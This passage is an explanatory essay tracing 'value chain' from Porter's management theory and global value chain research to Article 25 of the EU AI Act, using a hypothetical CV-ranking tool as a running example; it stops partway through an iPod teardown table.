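# The value chain: from an economic concept to a legal one in the EU's regulation of artificial intelligence

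## The terms, and how EU product law assigns duties

A value chain is the sequence of activities through which firms make, sell and support a good or service, viewed by what each activity costs and what it adds for the buyer. The management scholar Michael Porter introduced the term in 1985 to study a single firm, and economists later extended it to production that firms in several countries share. A supply chain is the sequence of firms and deliveries through which inputs reach the final user. A bicycle's supply chain shows who ships what to whom, while its value chain also shows who gains how much, and for doing what. In both, "upstream" means nearer to the inputs and "downstream" means nearer to the final user.

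Since 2024, "value chain" has also been a term in the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, is headed "Responsibilities along the AI value chain". It sets out which company is responsible for an AI system when several contributed to it, and does not deal with profit margins. Most of the legal mechanisms behind it come from the law on the safety of toys, lifts and pressure vessels, where officials use the term "supply chain".

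### The New Legislative Framework

The EU regulates most industrial products on a common template, the New Legislative Framework. Its central text, the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), provides model clauses that cover definitions, duties for each kind of business, and procedures for testing and certifying products. The Decision politically commits the EU institutions to reuse these clauses whenever they write a product law, and to justify any departure. It has no addressees and binds no company, so a clause takes effect only when a later law repeats it or refers to it. The European Commission's guidance, *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), explains how the clauses work once they are in force.

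Much depends on when a product is placed on the market. A manufacturer or importer does this when, in the course of business, it first supplies that product for distribution or use in the EU. Every later supply, for example from a wholesaler to a shop, is only "making available". The supply can be a sale or a gift, and the goods need not have moved, because an offer or agreement to transfer ownership or possession is enough. Manufacture must be complete, however, so a contract to build a machine next year does not count. Stock in the manufacturer's own warehouse, prototypes under test and exhibits at a trade fair do not count either. Products that a firm makes for its own use count only if the law on that kind of product covers own use.

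The rule applies to each item, not to a product line. Suppose a manufacturer has made 10,000 identical kettles and supplied half of them to a distributor before a new safety rule begins to apply. Shops may normally go on selling those 5,000, but the 5,000 still in the manufacturer's stock must meet the new rule. Before placing a product on the market, the manufacturer must also finish the risk assessment, the technical file, the declaration that the product conforms, and the marking.

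In EU product law, the manufacturer is whoever makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A supermarket that puts its brand on another company's toaster is therefore the toaster's manufacturer. The manufacturer must design the product to meet the legal requirements, carry out the conformity assessment or have it carried out, and write the technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must also sign the declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark, supply instructions, and correct or recall products that turn out not to comply. It may hire subcontractors for any of this but still has, in the European Commission's words, "the sole and ultimate responsibility".

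EU product law places so many duties on the manufacturer because, according to the Blue Guide, a manufacturer must understand both the design and the construction of a product before it can vouch for it. This also gives inspectors one company to go to, whose name is on the box. The same reasoning applies to components. *The new blue* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the Guide's 2022 edition added a passage on software, under which the manufacturer of the final product must foresee the risks of software inside it. This is difficult if the software came from another company and the manufacturer cannot see how it works.

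A manufacturer outside the EU has the same duties as one inside, but is harder to reach. Other roles partly make up for this.

An *authorised representative* is a person or company in the EU that acts for the manufacturer under a written mandate. Appointing one is optional under most product laws. The representative does administrative work, such as keeping the declaration and the technical file for the authorities, answering their requests, and cooperating with them when a product proves risky. It may not alter the product to make it comply, and generally may not write the technical file.

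An *importer* is the EU-based company that places a product from outside the EU on the market. It must make sure that the manufacturer has carried out the right conformity assessment, drawn up the technical file, affixed the mark and supplied the instructions. It must also add its name and address, and keep a copy of the declaration for ten years. If it doubts that the product conforms, it must hold the product back. It has to test samples only if a particular product law requires it.

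A *distributor* is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available. It must act with due care, which in practice means checking for the mark, the accompanying papers, the right languages and the names of the manufacturer and importer. It is not expected to hold the technical file. It must not sell a product that it knows is non-compliant, or that a professional with the same information should have assumed was non-compliant.

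These roles depend on what a business does. If an importer or distributor sells a product under its own name, or modifies it in a way that may affect compliance, the law treats it as the manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. The AI Act has a version of this rule in its article on the value chain.

The conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal requirements. The template offers several procedures, or "modules", and the legislator chooses among them for each product. In the lightest, the manufacturer checks its own production. In the heaviest, an outside organisation examines the design and approves the manufacturer's whole quality system. Such an organisation is called a "notified body" because a national authority has vetted it and notified the Commission of it. The manufacturer remains responsible even when a notified body is involved.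 Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. They make the assessment easier because a manufacturer that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act adapts this template for AI. Its definitions are in Article 3, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The manufacturer's counterpart is the *provider*, meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark. The Act keeps authorised representatives, importers and distributors, and adds the *deployer*, meaning whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than in a personal, non-professional activity.

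The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a provider's supply of a system for its own use. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is therefore a provider, even if it never sells the system.

An AI system is something a person can use. It takes in data and works out predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is a component that can do a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. A large language model is a general-purpose model, for example, and the chat application around it is a system. The Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

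For systems there are four tiers, which the European Commission's *AI Act* web page sets out:

- Nine practices are illegal, among them social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent.
- High-risk systems are lawful, but only under strict conditions.
- Some other systems carry duties of transparency. Providers of image generators, for example, must mark the output as artificial.
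- The rest, which is most AI, has no specific duties under the tiers.

An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is under product law, when the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. The Commission's page gives CV-sorting software as an example.

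The second route depends on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same language model can be built into a recipe assistant and a recruitment tool, but only the recruitment tool is high-risk. The company that trained the model may have had neither use in mind, whereas a toaster manufacturer usually knows what its product will be used for.

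The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, much as EU law does for lifts. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need assessment by a notified body, so the provider of a CV-sorting tool, for example, assesses its own system.

Most of these high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the chapter on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and most of the remaining rules since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August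 2028 for regulated products.

The legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the system were late. The Commission had proposed to make the start depend on the standards being ready. The Parliament and the Council settled on fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others.

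The Omnibus also has a transitional rule that works differently from the kettle example. If a provider has lawfully placed even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the high-risk duties long after they start, until its provider changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is hard to tell how much the exemption will matter, because providers change software often and much will depend on which changes count as significant.

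### The companies in the running example

The following sections use one example. A US company makes a general-purpose model. A Dutch software firm builds a tool on it that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and sells the tool under its own name. A German grocery retailer buys the tool and uses it to shortlist applicants for jobs in its shops. The retailer does not resell the tool, so it is not a distributor.

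In a variant, a vendor in Canada supplies the finished tool. A Belgian company imports it under the vendor's name and sells it to a Spanish reseller, which sells it to the same German retailer.

| Company | Role under the AI Act | Nearest role in product law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US model maker | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Usually none (supplier of a component) |
| Dutch software firm | Provider of a high-risk AI system; also a "downstream provider", since its system contains a model | Manufacturer |
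| German retailer | Deployer | None (final user) |
| Canadian vendor | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manufacturer outside the EU |
| Belgian importer | Importer | Importer |
| Spanish reseller | Distributor | Distributor |

The arrangement is realistic. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through two similar cases. In one, a retailer buys a system for screening applications and later reconfigures it. In the other, a company builds a recruiting tool on a licensed general-purpose system. The paper belongs to a series by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft.

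Product law fits the variant quite well. The Canadian tool is treated much as a Canadian kettle would be, with an importer checking the vendor's work and a reseller checking the markings and documents. One difference is that the importer's role depends on where the product comes from for a kettle, but under the AI Act it depends on whose name the system bears, and that person or company must be established outside the EU.

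The main example fits less well at both ends of the chain. The German retailer decides how the tool affects applicants, but the product-law template has no role for a user. The tool's behaviour depends largely on the US company's model, but product law would usually treat that company as a background supplier and hold the Dutch firm responsible for the whole product. The AI Act does give the model maker duties of its own. But the Act's definitions of importer and distributor mention only AI systems, so no importer has to check the American model when it reaches the Netherlands. The only intermediary that the definitions provide for a model is an authorised representative, who acts on the model maker's behalf.

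## Economic theory: Porter's value chain of the firm

In *Competitive Advantage*, Porter (1985) set out to explain why firms in the same industry often earn very different profits from similar products. He thought earlier explanations based on a firm's overall size or market share were too simple, because size affects the cost of some kinds of work far more than others, and a large market share is often the result of an advantage rather than its cause. The consultancy McKinsey had already divided firms into broad functions such as manufacturing and marketing. Porter divided them into narrower activities, such as processing orders, assembling products and training staff, to examine what each one costs and what it does for the buyer.

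A manager uses the method to find out where a firm's advantage over its rivals comes from. The firm may do something more cheaply than they do, or it may do something that buyers will pay extra for, which Porter calls differentiation. He defines value as the amount buyers are willing to pay for what a firm provides, and he measures it by total revenue. The margin is what remains after the firm has paid for all its activities:

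margin = revenue − total cost of the activities

Porter defines value as the amount buyers are willing to pay, but he measures it by revenue, which counts only what they do pay. If a retailer pays €50,000 for a tool but would have paid €60,000, the seller's value chain leaves out the other €10,000.

Porter drew each chain for a *business unit*, meaning a firm's activities in one industry. He argued that a chain for a whole industry would hide the differences between competing firms. People Express and United Airlines, for example, were both airlines but ran their boarding gates, crews and aircraft differently. The "AI value chain" of Article 25 runs across several companies, so it is not a value chain in Porter's sense. It is closer to what he called a *value system*: the connected chains of a firm, its suppliers, its distributors and its buyers.

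### The nine activities, with numbers

Porter sorted a firm's work into nine categories. Five are *primary activities*, which create the product, sell and deliver it, and help the buyer after the sale. They are inbound logistics (receiving and storing inputs), operations (turning inputs into the product), outbound logistics (getting the product to the buyer), marketing and sales, and service (such as installation, training and repair). The other four are *support activities*: procurement, technology development, human resource management and firm infrastructure (general management, planning, finance, accounting, legal work, government affairs and quality management).

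Suppose the Dutch firm sells its CV-ranking tool to 200 employers for €50,000 a year each, which gives it annual revenue of €10 million. The figures in this example are invented.

| Activity | What the firm does | Cost now (€ million) | Cost with more testing (€ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inbound logistics | Receives and stores CVs and job descriptions | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Operations | Runs the tool, including €1.5 million in fees to the US model maker | 2.4 | 2.4 |
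| Outbound logistics | Delivers rankings to the employers' own software | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Marketing and sales | Advertises, demonstrates and prices the tool | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Service | Installs the tool, trains recruiters, answers support calls | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Procurement | Chooses and monitors suppliers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Technology development | Designs and tests new versions | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Human resource management | Hires and trains the firm's own staff | 0.3 | 0.3 |
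| Firm infrastructure | Management, finance and legal work | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Total cost** | | **9.0** | **8.8** |
| **Margin** | | **1.0** | **1.2** |

The firm starts with a margin of €1 million, or 10% of revenue. Fees paid to the model maker are in operations because Porter uses "procurement" to mean the work of buying, not the things bought. Other entries require judgement. Order processing, for instance, can belong to logistics or marketing, and Porter advises putting an activity where it contributes most to the firm's advantage. He would split a category further when its parts have different economics, could do much to set the product apart, or make up a large or growing share of cost.

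The manager can learn from these costs by comparing them with a rival's. If a competitor has the same price and the same number of customers but spends only €1 million on service, the manager's company has a €600,000 cost disadvantage in service. In practice, this comparison is hard to make because companies keep such details secret and their accounts seldom break costs down by activity.

A simpler method would look only at value added, which Porter defines as the selling price less the cost of purchased raw materials. He rejected this method because it arbitrarily separates raw materials from a firm's other purchases and draws attention away from savings that the firm and its suppliers could make together. The distinction is hard to apply to the Dutch firm, since it is unclear whether access to a language model is a raw material.

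### Linkages

The last column of the table shows a *linkage*, Porter's term for a relationship between how a firm performs one activity and what another activity costs or achieves. In one of his examples, inspecting finished goods more closely makes them more reliable, which reduces the cost of servicing them.

The Dutch firm at first answers 20,000 support calls a year, at €50 each. It then spends an extra €300,000 on testing new versions before release, and calls fall to 10,000. Service costs drop by €500,000, so the margin rises by €200,000, to 12% of revenue. One reason firms miss such savings is that the head of development goes over budget while the head of service gets the credit. Porter observed that the gains often span departments and that a firm's information systems may not measure them.

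More testing does not always increase the margin. The first €300,000 is worth spending if it prevents more than 6,000 calls. If a second €300,000 prevents only another 4,000, it saves €200,000 and reduces the margin by €100,000. The firm should therefore add testing for as long as each extra euro saves more than a euro elsewhere or brings in more than a euro of revenue. Porter calls this optimisation. Other linkages require coordination, for example when a firm must release a new version and train its customers' recruiters in the same week.

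Linkages also run between companies. A supplier that inspects its goods before shipping them can spare its customer from inspecting them on arrival. Similarly, if the US company tested each new version of its model on recruitment tasks, the Dutch firm might need to do less testing. The two companies would then have to agree on who pays for the work and who keeps the saving.

The value system in this example begins with the US company and ends with the German retailer. In the variant where the vendor is Canadian, the Belgian importer and the Spanish reseller are what Porter calls channels. Each seller adds its margin to the price, so the retailer ultimately pays all the margins. The tool becomes an input to the retailer's own value chain, under human resource management, and is worth buying if it makes hiring cheaper or better.

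The job applicant is outside this system because she neither buys nor supplies anything. Suppose the Dutch firm could spend another €100,000 to test whether its tool ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones. Rejected applicants do not complain to the firm, and may not know that the tool exists. If no employer will pay more for a fairer tool, and the firm expects no fines, claims or lost contracts, the test only lowers its margin from €1.2 million to €1.1 million. A law can change that calculation by making the harm expensive for the firm. Porter's method would then count the expense, but because he designed it to explain profits, it does not help decide whether the model maker, the software firm or the retailer should bear it.

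### Where legal compliance sits

Porter lists "legal" under firm infrastructure, one of the support activities. Like every other activity, legal work costs the firm money, and it is worthwhile if it lowers some other cost or raises what buyers will pay. Porter wrote that good relations with regulators can be among a telephone company's most important sources of advantage, although managers sometimes treat infrastructure as mere overhead.

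In *La cadena de valor ética y jurídica de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), the legal scholar Pompeu Casanovas shows how the scheme applies to AI. Collecting data, training the model and putting it into operation are primary activities. Legal compliance and risk management are support activities, as is data governance, a placement he objects to. He also quotes Porter's later argument that regulation can stimulate innovation, since firms have incomplete information and do not always find the best course by themselves.

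The infrastructure category includes only part of what a law like the AI Act costs a company. The Dutch firm's lawyers fall under infrastructure, but its testing falls under technology development and its training of recruiters under service. Porter found that quality assurance was similarly spread across nearly every part of a firm, often unrecognised. To find the full cost of compliance, a manager would have to add up costs from most rows of the table.

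### Firms that do not work in a line

Porter held that his categories apply in any industry. Stabell and Fjeldstad (1998), in *Configuring Value for Competitive Advantage*, doubted this after supervising value chain analyses of more than two dozen firms. The categories suited manufacturers but worked badly for many services. Uninsured people, for example, are not raw material that an insurance company turns into a product. Analysts of banks either treated deposits as the raw material for loans or classed nearly everything the bank did as operations. They could not treat both savers and borrowers as customers, and they focused on the cost of handling each transaction, although a bank's profit depends heavily on interest rates and risk.

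Stabell and Fjeldstad kept the value chain for firms that turn inputs into products and added two other models, drawing on organisation theorist James Thompson's 1967 typology. A *value shop* solves a particular client's problem, as a hospital or an architect does. Its staff define the problem, generate solutions, choose one, carry it out and evaluate the result, after which they may start again. A *value network* connects customers with one another, either directly, as a telephone company does, or indirectly, as a bank does through a pool of deposits. It simultaneously recruits members and manages their contracts, provides the connections, and runs the infrastructure.

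| | Chain | Shop | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creates value by | Turning inputs into products | Solving a client's problem | Linking customers |
| Order of activities | One after another | In repeated cycles | All at once |
| Main effect of size | Lowers the cost of each unit | Signals success, with little effect on cost | Lowers costs and makes the service more useful |
| Ties between firms | Supplier to producer to distributor | Referral and subcontracting | Layers of services that run together |

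Of Stabell and Fjeldstad's models, the value shop is the closest to the legal question of who is responsible. A general practitioner who refers a patient to a specialist often hands over the problem permanently, whereas an oil company that subcontracts drilling keeps both the problem and the control. The Dutch firm's use of the US model seems closer to the oil company's subcontracting. However, Stabell and Fjeldstad were describing how professionals divide work, not who is liable when it goes wrong. They also presented their scheme as hypotheses that needed further research, and expected most firms to combine several models.

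An earlier objection, made by Normann and Ramírez (1993) in *From value chain to value constellation*, was that the chain is an "old industrial model" because it assumes a fixed set of activities. They argued that successful companies rearrange the roles of suppliers, partners and customers, and offer things that customers use to create value for themselves. Danish pharmacies, for example, used a health care reform to change how they dealt with patients, doctors, hospitals and drug makers, and so enlarged their role and their profits. Kippenberger (1997), in *Do value constellations supersede value chains?*, argued that value arises in how the customer uses the product, whereas in the chain model suppliers add it in sequence.

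This applies well to the CV tool. The German retailer writes the job description and its recruiters decide how far to trust the ranking, so two employers can get very different results from the same software. Porter's view differs from this less than the slogan suggests, since he too held that a product's value depends on its role in the buyer's activities. The difference is that the buyer in a constellation helps to produce that value instead of receiving it from the seller, as Porter's buyer does.

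In *The Delta Model*, Hax and Wilde (1999) criticised Porter for allowing only two routes to success, low cost and differentiation. They argued that both amount to having the best product, and they found two other strategies in their research on more than 100 companies. In "customer solutions", a company sells a bundle of products and services that fits one client's needs. In "system lock-in", it owns a standard on which other companies build. Microsoft's operating system was neither the cheapest nor, in their view, the best, but customers bought it because most applications ran on it, and developers wrote for it because most customers had it. The same loop protected the US Yellow Pages, telephone directories in which businesses advertised. After the market opened in 1984, new publishers offered discounts of 50% to 70%, but the incumbents kept 85% of the market.

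According to MIT Sloan, the business school where he developed the model, Hax also objected to the emphasis on beating rivals because he thought it led to an obsession with what competitors do. He and Wilde drew many of their lessons from companies that were doing well at the time, a common weakness in management research. One of them, MCI WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting fraud. The lock-in argument is stronger than the rest because it gives a mechanism, and the Yellow Pages case shows that mechanism holding despite a large price difference.

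### Which shape fits software and platforms

No single model fits every software business. The value chain fits the CV tool only loosely, because inbound and outbound logistics make up just €0.7 million of the firm's €9 million in costs, and supplying one more customer requires little extra production. Technology development, which Porter classes as a support activity, creates most of what distinguishes the tool. The value shop describes this work better, since it runs in cycles of design, testing and revision. The value network fits poorly, because one employer gains little when another subscribes, unless the firm uses the new customer's data to improve the tool for everyone.

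A website where employers and applicants find each other is a network. Describing it as a chain would treat applicants as raw material, which is the same mistake as with insurance. In a network, applicants are customers too, and the site has a commercial reason to treat them decently because employers will leave if applicants do.

The owner of an operating system or an app store depends for its profits on outside developers, who are neither its suppliers nor its distributors. The Delta model includes such companies, which Hax and Wilde call *complementors*, while a linear chain omits them. Porter devoted a chapter to complementary products but left them out of his diagram of the chain. The evidence in *Value Creation in E-Business*, an analysis of 59 internet businesses, also favours a wider view. It traces their value to novelty, lock-in, complementary products and efficiency, and concludes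 that the arrangement of the value chain cannot account for all of it.

The US model maker has features of each type. It turns data and computing power into a model, as a factory would, and its research proceeds by trial and error, as in a shop. It could also come to own a locked-in standard if thousands of firms built on its model, though only if switching to another was costly for them.

The model's supplier may also relate to the Dutch firm differently from the way a parts supplier relates to a factory. If the tool sends each CV to the model over the internet, both companies' systems must work when the retailer asks for a ranking. Stabell and Fjeldstad describe this arrangement in electronic payments, where one company clears the transactions and a telephone company carries them. The Dutch firm then depends on a component that remains under its supplier's control and that the supplier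 may be able to change after the tool has been sold, whereas a kettle maker can inspect a heating element once and then build it in.

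## Economic research on global value chains

Porter started with one firm and worked outwards to its suppliers and buyers. Other researchers, mostly sociologists, started with a finished product and worked back through everyone who had helped to make it, in any country. They wanted to know why some of these people and places earned so much more than others. Their work led to the term *global value chain*, which means a value chain whose activities take place at firms in several countries.

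### From commodity chains to global value chains

Terence Hopkins and Immanuel Wallerstein introduced an older term, "commodity chain", in 1977, and in 1986 they defined it as all the linked work and production steps that lead to a finished good. They belonged to the world-systems school, which studies capitalism as one economy spanning many states. Researchers in this school reconstructed commodity chains for shipping and wheat flour in the centuries before 1800, partly to show that cross-border production was not new.

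The school held that every chain combines "core" activities, which earn high returns because few competitors can enter, with more competitive "peripheral" activities, which earn little, and that rich countries are those with a large share of the core activities. The sociologist Jennifer Bair, who recounts this history in *Commodity Chains in and of the World-System* (2014), notes a later criticism that this explanation was largely circular, because a country's activities nearly defined the position they were supposed to explain. Hopkins and Wallerstein also counted the work of raising and sustaining the workforce, much of which women do without pay, but most later research on chains left it out.

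Research on commodity chains changed direction in 1994, when Gary Gereffi and Miguel Korzeniewicz published a volume of papers from a world-systems conference. Bair describes the break in *From Commodity Chains to Value Chains and Back Again?*. Wallerstein wanted to study each chain as a whole, and thought "national development" was meaningless because one country's rise leaves the hierarchy of countries in place. Gereffi and his colleagues instead studied relations between firms in present-day industries. They asked how a supplier or a country could move into better-paid work, which they called *upgrading*. A garment factory upgrades when it begins to design clothes as well as sew them.

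Gereffi proposed describing any chain by its steps from raw material to product, its geography, its governance and its institutional context. Most later studies dealt with governance. In this literature, *chain governance* is the way a *lead firm*, rather than a government, coordinates and controls the other companies in a chain, whether or not it owns them.

Gereffi's best-known distinction is between *producer-driven* and *buyer-driven* chains, which differ in the type of company that leads them. In producer-driven chains, such as those for cars, a large manufacturer controls several tiers of suppliers and often owns them. In buyer-driven chains, such as those for clothing, the lead firm is a retailer or a brand that may own no factories. Gereffi's 1994 chapter *The Organization of Buyer-Driven Global Commodity Chains* examined how US retailers shape production overseas. In a passage that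 *Commodity Chains and Economic Development* quotes, he attributed the profits of such firms to design, sales, marketing and financial services, which let them act as "strategic brokers" between foreign factories and consumers at home.

In a buyer-driven chain, the company that controls the suppliers often also has the heaviest legal duties, because EU product law treats the brand owner as the manufacturer. The CV-ranking tool bears the Dutch firm's name, but that firm is only a small customer of the US model maker and probably has little say in how that company builds its models.

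By the early 2000s many of these researchers had replaced "commodity chain" with the broader "global value chain", and the World Bank and the World Trade Organization adopted it too. The new term resembled Porter's "value chain", but the researchers still studied who controlled the chains and how the gains were divided. Bair thought the focus on upgrading was too narrow because researchers concentrated on individual firms and seldom considered how one supplier's success affected others.

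The sociologist Matthew Mahutga tested who gains from value chains, using hourly wages in the car and clothing industries across 96 countries. He inferred each country's position in the chain from trade data. In both industries, wages were higher where lead firms predominated, which would not be expected if chains benefited everyone equally. Bair reports, however, that Mahutga found falling wages among dependent suppliers only in clothing, and only after 1980, once large buyers could make factories in many low-cost countries compete with one another. Because the study measured wages, it does not show how much of the gain went to the suppliers' owners.

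### Five forms of chain governance

The distinction between buyers and producers identified the powerful firm but did not explain why some lead firms own their suppliers, some work closely with them and others only place orders. In *The Governance of Global Value Chains* (2005), Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon tried to explain these differences by the characteristics of the transaction. They drew on transaction cost economics, which studies the costs of agreeing on and enforcing deals, and on research into how suppliers acquire skills.

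Their theory has three variables:

- *Complexity* is how much information and knowledge the companies must exchange for the transaction to work, especially about the product and how to make it.
- *Codifiability* is how far they can put that information into a standard form, such as a drawing or a technical specification, which another firm can use without special investment.
- *Supplier capability* is how well actual and potential suppliers can meet the requirements.

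Each variable is either high or low, and the combinations yield five forms.

| Form | Complexity | Codifiability | Supplier capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | Low | High | High |
| Modular | High | High | High |
| Relational | High | Low | High |
| Captive | High | High | Low |
| Hierarchy | High | Low | Low |

Three yes-or-no variables allow eight combinations, of which the theory includes five. It leaves out two because a simple transaction is unlikely to be hard to codify. In the third, the transaction is simple and easy to codify but the supplier still cannot manage it, so the buyer goes elsewhere and no relationship forms.

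A clothing retailer could encounter all five. If it buys plain white T-shirts from a catalogue, it needs to know little more than the price, and it can easily change supplier. This is a *market* link. If it sends a complete digital pattern to a factory that can source the cloth and make the garment without help, the link is *modular*. The retailer passes on a lot of information, but in a form that other factories could use too.

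If the retailer and a mill instead develop a new fabric together, their link is *relational*. Much of what they learn is hard to write down, so they meet often, come to depend on each other and rely on trust. In a *captive* link, the instructions are clear but the factory lacks the skills to carry them out alone. The retailer supervises the factory closely and limits it to a narrow task, such as sewing pre-cut pieces, and the factory would find it hard to leave. If the retailer can neither write the instructions down nor find a capable supplier, it makes the clothes itself, which is called *hierarchy*.

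With each row down the table, the lead firm coordinates more directly and the imbalance of power grows. A chain can also change from one form to another. Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon give the example of British supermarkets buying Kenyan vegetables. The supermarkets had relied on wholesale markets, but as they came to care more about quality, variety and food safety, they had to exchange more information with exporters and formed closer relationships with them. US electronics companies moved in a different direction, from making most products in-house to handing production to contractors once they could describe their designs in standard formats.

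The theory is useful because it makes predictions. For example, better standards should turn relational links into modular ones, and more skilled suppliers should move out of captive ones. However, the variables have no fixed thresholds, so two researchers may classify the same transaction differently. A lead firm can also influence the variables by training a supplier or refusing to. Finally, each of the five forms describes a link between two companies, but a long chain may contain several forms. *Explaining Governance in Global Value Chains* (Ponte and Sturgeon, 2014) extended the theory to whole chains, including those with more than one centre of power.

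### The CV tool as a test of the theory

Applying Gereffi, Humphrey and Sturgeon's theory to the running example is an extrapolation, because they did not write about AI. The Dutch firm accesses the US model through an *application programming interface* (API), a documented set of commands through which one company's software uses another's. The firm sends the text of a CV with instructions, receives text back and pays by the amount of text.

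At first sight, this is a market link because the exchange is simple, the interface is standard and the supplier is highly capable. The Dutch firm can sign up without speaking to the model maker.

The classification changes if the Dutch firm needs to know more. For example, it might need to know how the model treats older applicants, what data it was trained on and when the next version will replace it. The link becomes modular if a standard document supplies this information, and relational if engineers from the two companies have to work it out together. If the model maker launched its own CV tool, the model and the tool would be in one hierarchy. Like the supermarkets' food-safety requirements, a legal duty to obtain such information could turn a purchase at a posted price into a closer relationship.

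The theory explains power less well. In its captive chains, the supplier is the weaker party, but here it may be the customer. The Dutch firm has written its instructions and tests around one model, and would have to redo much of that work to switch to another. The model maker can change its prices, terms and versions for all its customers at once, without supervising any of them. It would then have a great deal of power with very little coordination, whereas the theory predicts that the two rise together. How much power it has depends on how many comparable models are available and on how the Dutch firm gets access. If the firm can download a model and run it on its own computers, the model maker cannot change that copy later.

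### Measuring value added across countries

Economists use *value added* to find out who gains from a chain, since knowing who controls it is not enough. A firm's value added is what it receives for its output minus what it pays other firms for inputs. It goes to wages, profits and the cost of using up equipment. This definition subtracts more than the one Porter rejected, which subtracted only raw materials.

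Ordinary trade statistics are misleading because they record a good's full price each time it crosses a border, including the value of parts from elsewhere. *Input-output analysis*, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, addresses this by tracing who buys from whom. In *Slicing Up Global Value Chains*, Timmer, Erumban and colleagues (2014) used the World Input-Output Database to trace all the labour and capital that a final product requires, directly or through suppliers.

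A small example with three companies shows the method. As in the earlier example, the Dutch firm sells €10 million of its tool to employers and pays the US model maker €1.5 million. Suppose that the model maker pays €0.6 million to a data centre in Finland, and that the three companies buy nothing else from other firms.

| Company | Sales (€ million) | Inputs bought (€ million) | Value added (€ million) |
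| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finnish data centre | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| US model maker | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Dutch software firm | 10.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| **Total** | **12.1** | **2.1** | **10.0** |

Total sales count the inputs more than once, so they exceed what employers paid by €2.1 million. Value added sums to exactly €10 million. The trade figures would record €1.5 million of US exports to the Netherlands, although only €0.9 million of that value originated in the United States.

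With thousands of industries, economists cannot follow each purchase by hand. They first work out how much of each input an industry needs per euro of output. Here the Dutch firm needs €0.15 of model access for each euro of sales, and the model maker needs €0.40 of computing. These coefficients form a matrix *A*. If *f* is the list of final sales and *x* the list of each industry's total output, then:

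x = f + Ax, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹f

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The formula adds up successive rounds of purchases. Producing €10 million of tools requires €1.5 million of model access, which requires €0.6 million of computing. Multiplying each output by that industry's value added per euro of sales (1.00 for the data centre, 0.60 for the model maker and 0.85 for the Dutch firm) gives the last column of the table. The formula also works when a chain loops back on itself, as it would if the Finnish company used the Dutch tool to hire its staff.

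Real input-output tables have rows for industries, not companies. The calculation therefore treats the Dutch firm as an average member of its industry, even if it buys far more AI than others. It also assigns income to the country where a business records it, although the profit may belong to owners elsewhere.

A multinational can partly choose that country through *transfer pricing*, the setting of prices for sales between its own subsidiaries. Suppose the US company has the firms that supply employers' software pay an Irish subsidiary, which keeps €0.8 million of the Dutch firm's €1.5 million and passes on €0.7 million to the US parent for the use of the model. After the parent pays the data centre, only €0.1 million of value added remains in the United States and Ireland has gained €0.8 million, although the same engineers have done the same work in the same place.

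This is hardest to detect for intangibles such as software, patents and brands, because they have no obvious location and often no market price. The usual accounts treat whatever is left after wages as income from capital, so they combine the earnings of a machine with those of a trademark. Timmer and colleagues found, to their surprise, that emerging economies specialise in capital-intensive activities. That result shows how large the non-wage share is, but not how much of it comes from factories, intangibles or market power.

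### Who gained from an iPod

A *teardown* study examines a single product instead of relying on industry averages. Analysts take the product apart, identify its components and estimate what each one cost. *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?* (Linden, Kraemer and Dedrick, 2007) used a teardown report on a video iPod that Apple began selling in October 2005 for $299.

They estimated that shops and distributors together took 25% of that price, so Apple received about $224. The inputs cost about $144, which left Apple with $80.

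| Part of the $299 price | Estimated amount |
| --- | --- |
| Shop's margin | $45 |
| Distributor's margin | $30 |
| Apple's gross profit | $80 |
| Hard drive | $73 |
| Display | $20 |
| Two main chips from US suppliers | $13 |
| Assembly and testing | $4 |
| More than 400 other inputs | $34 |

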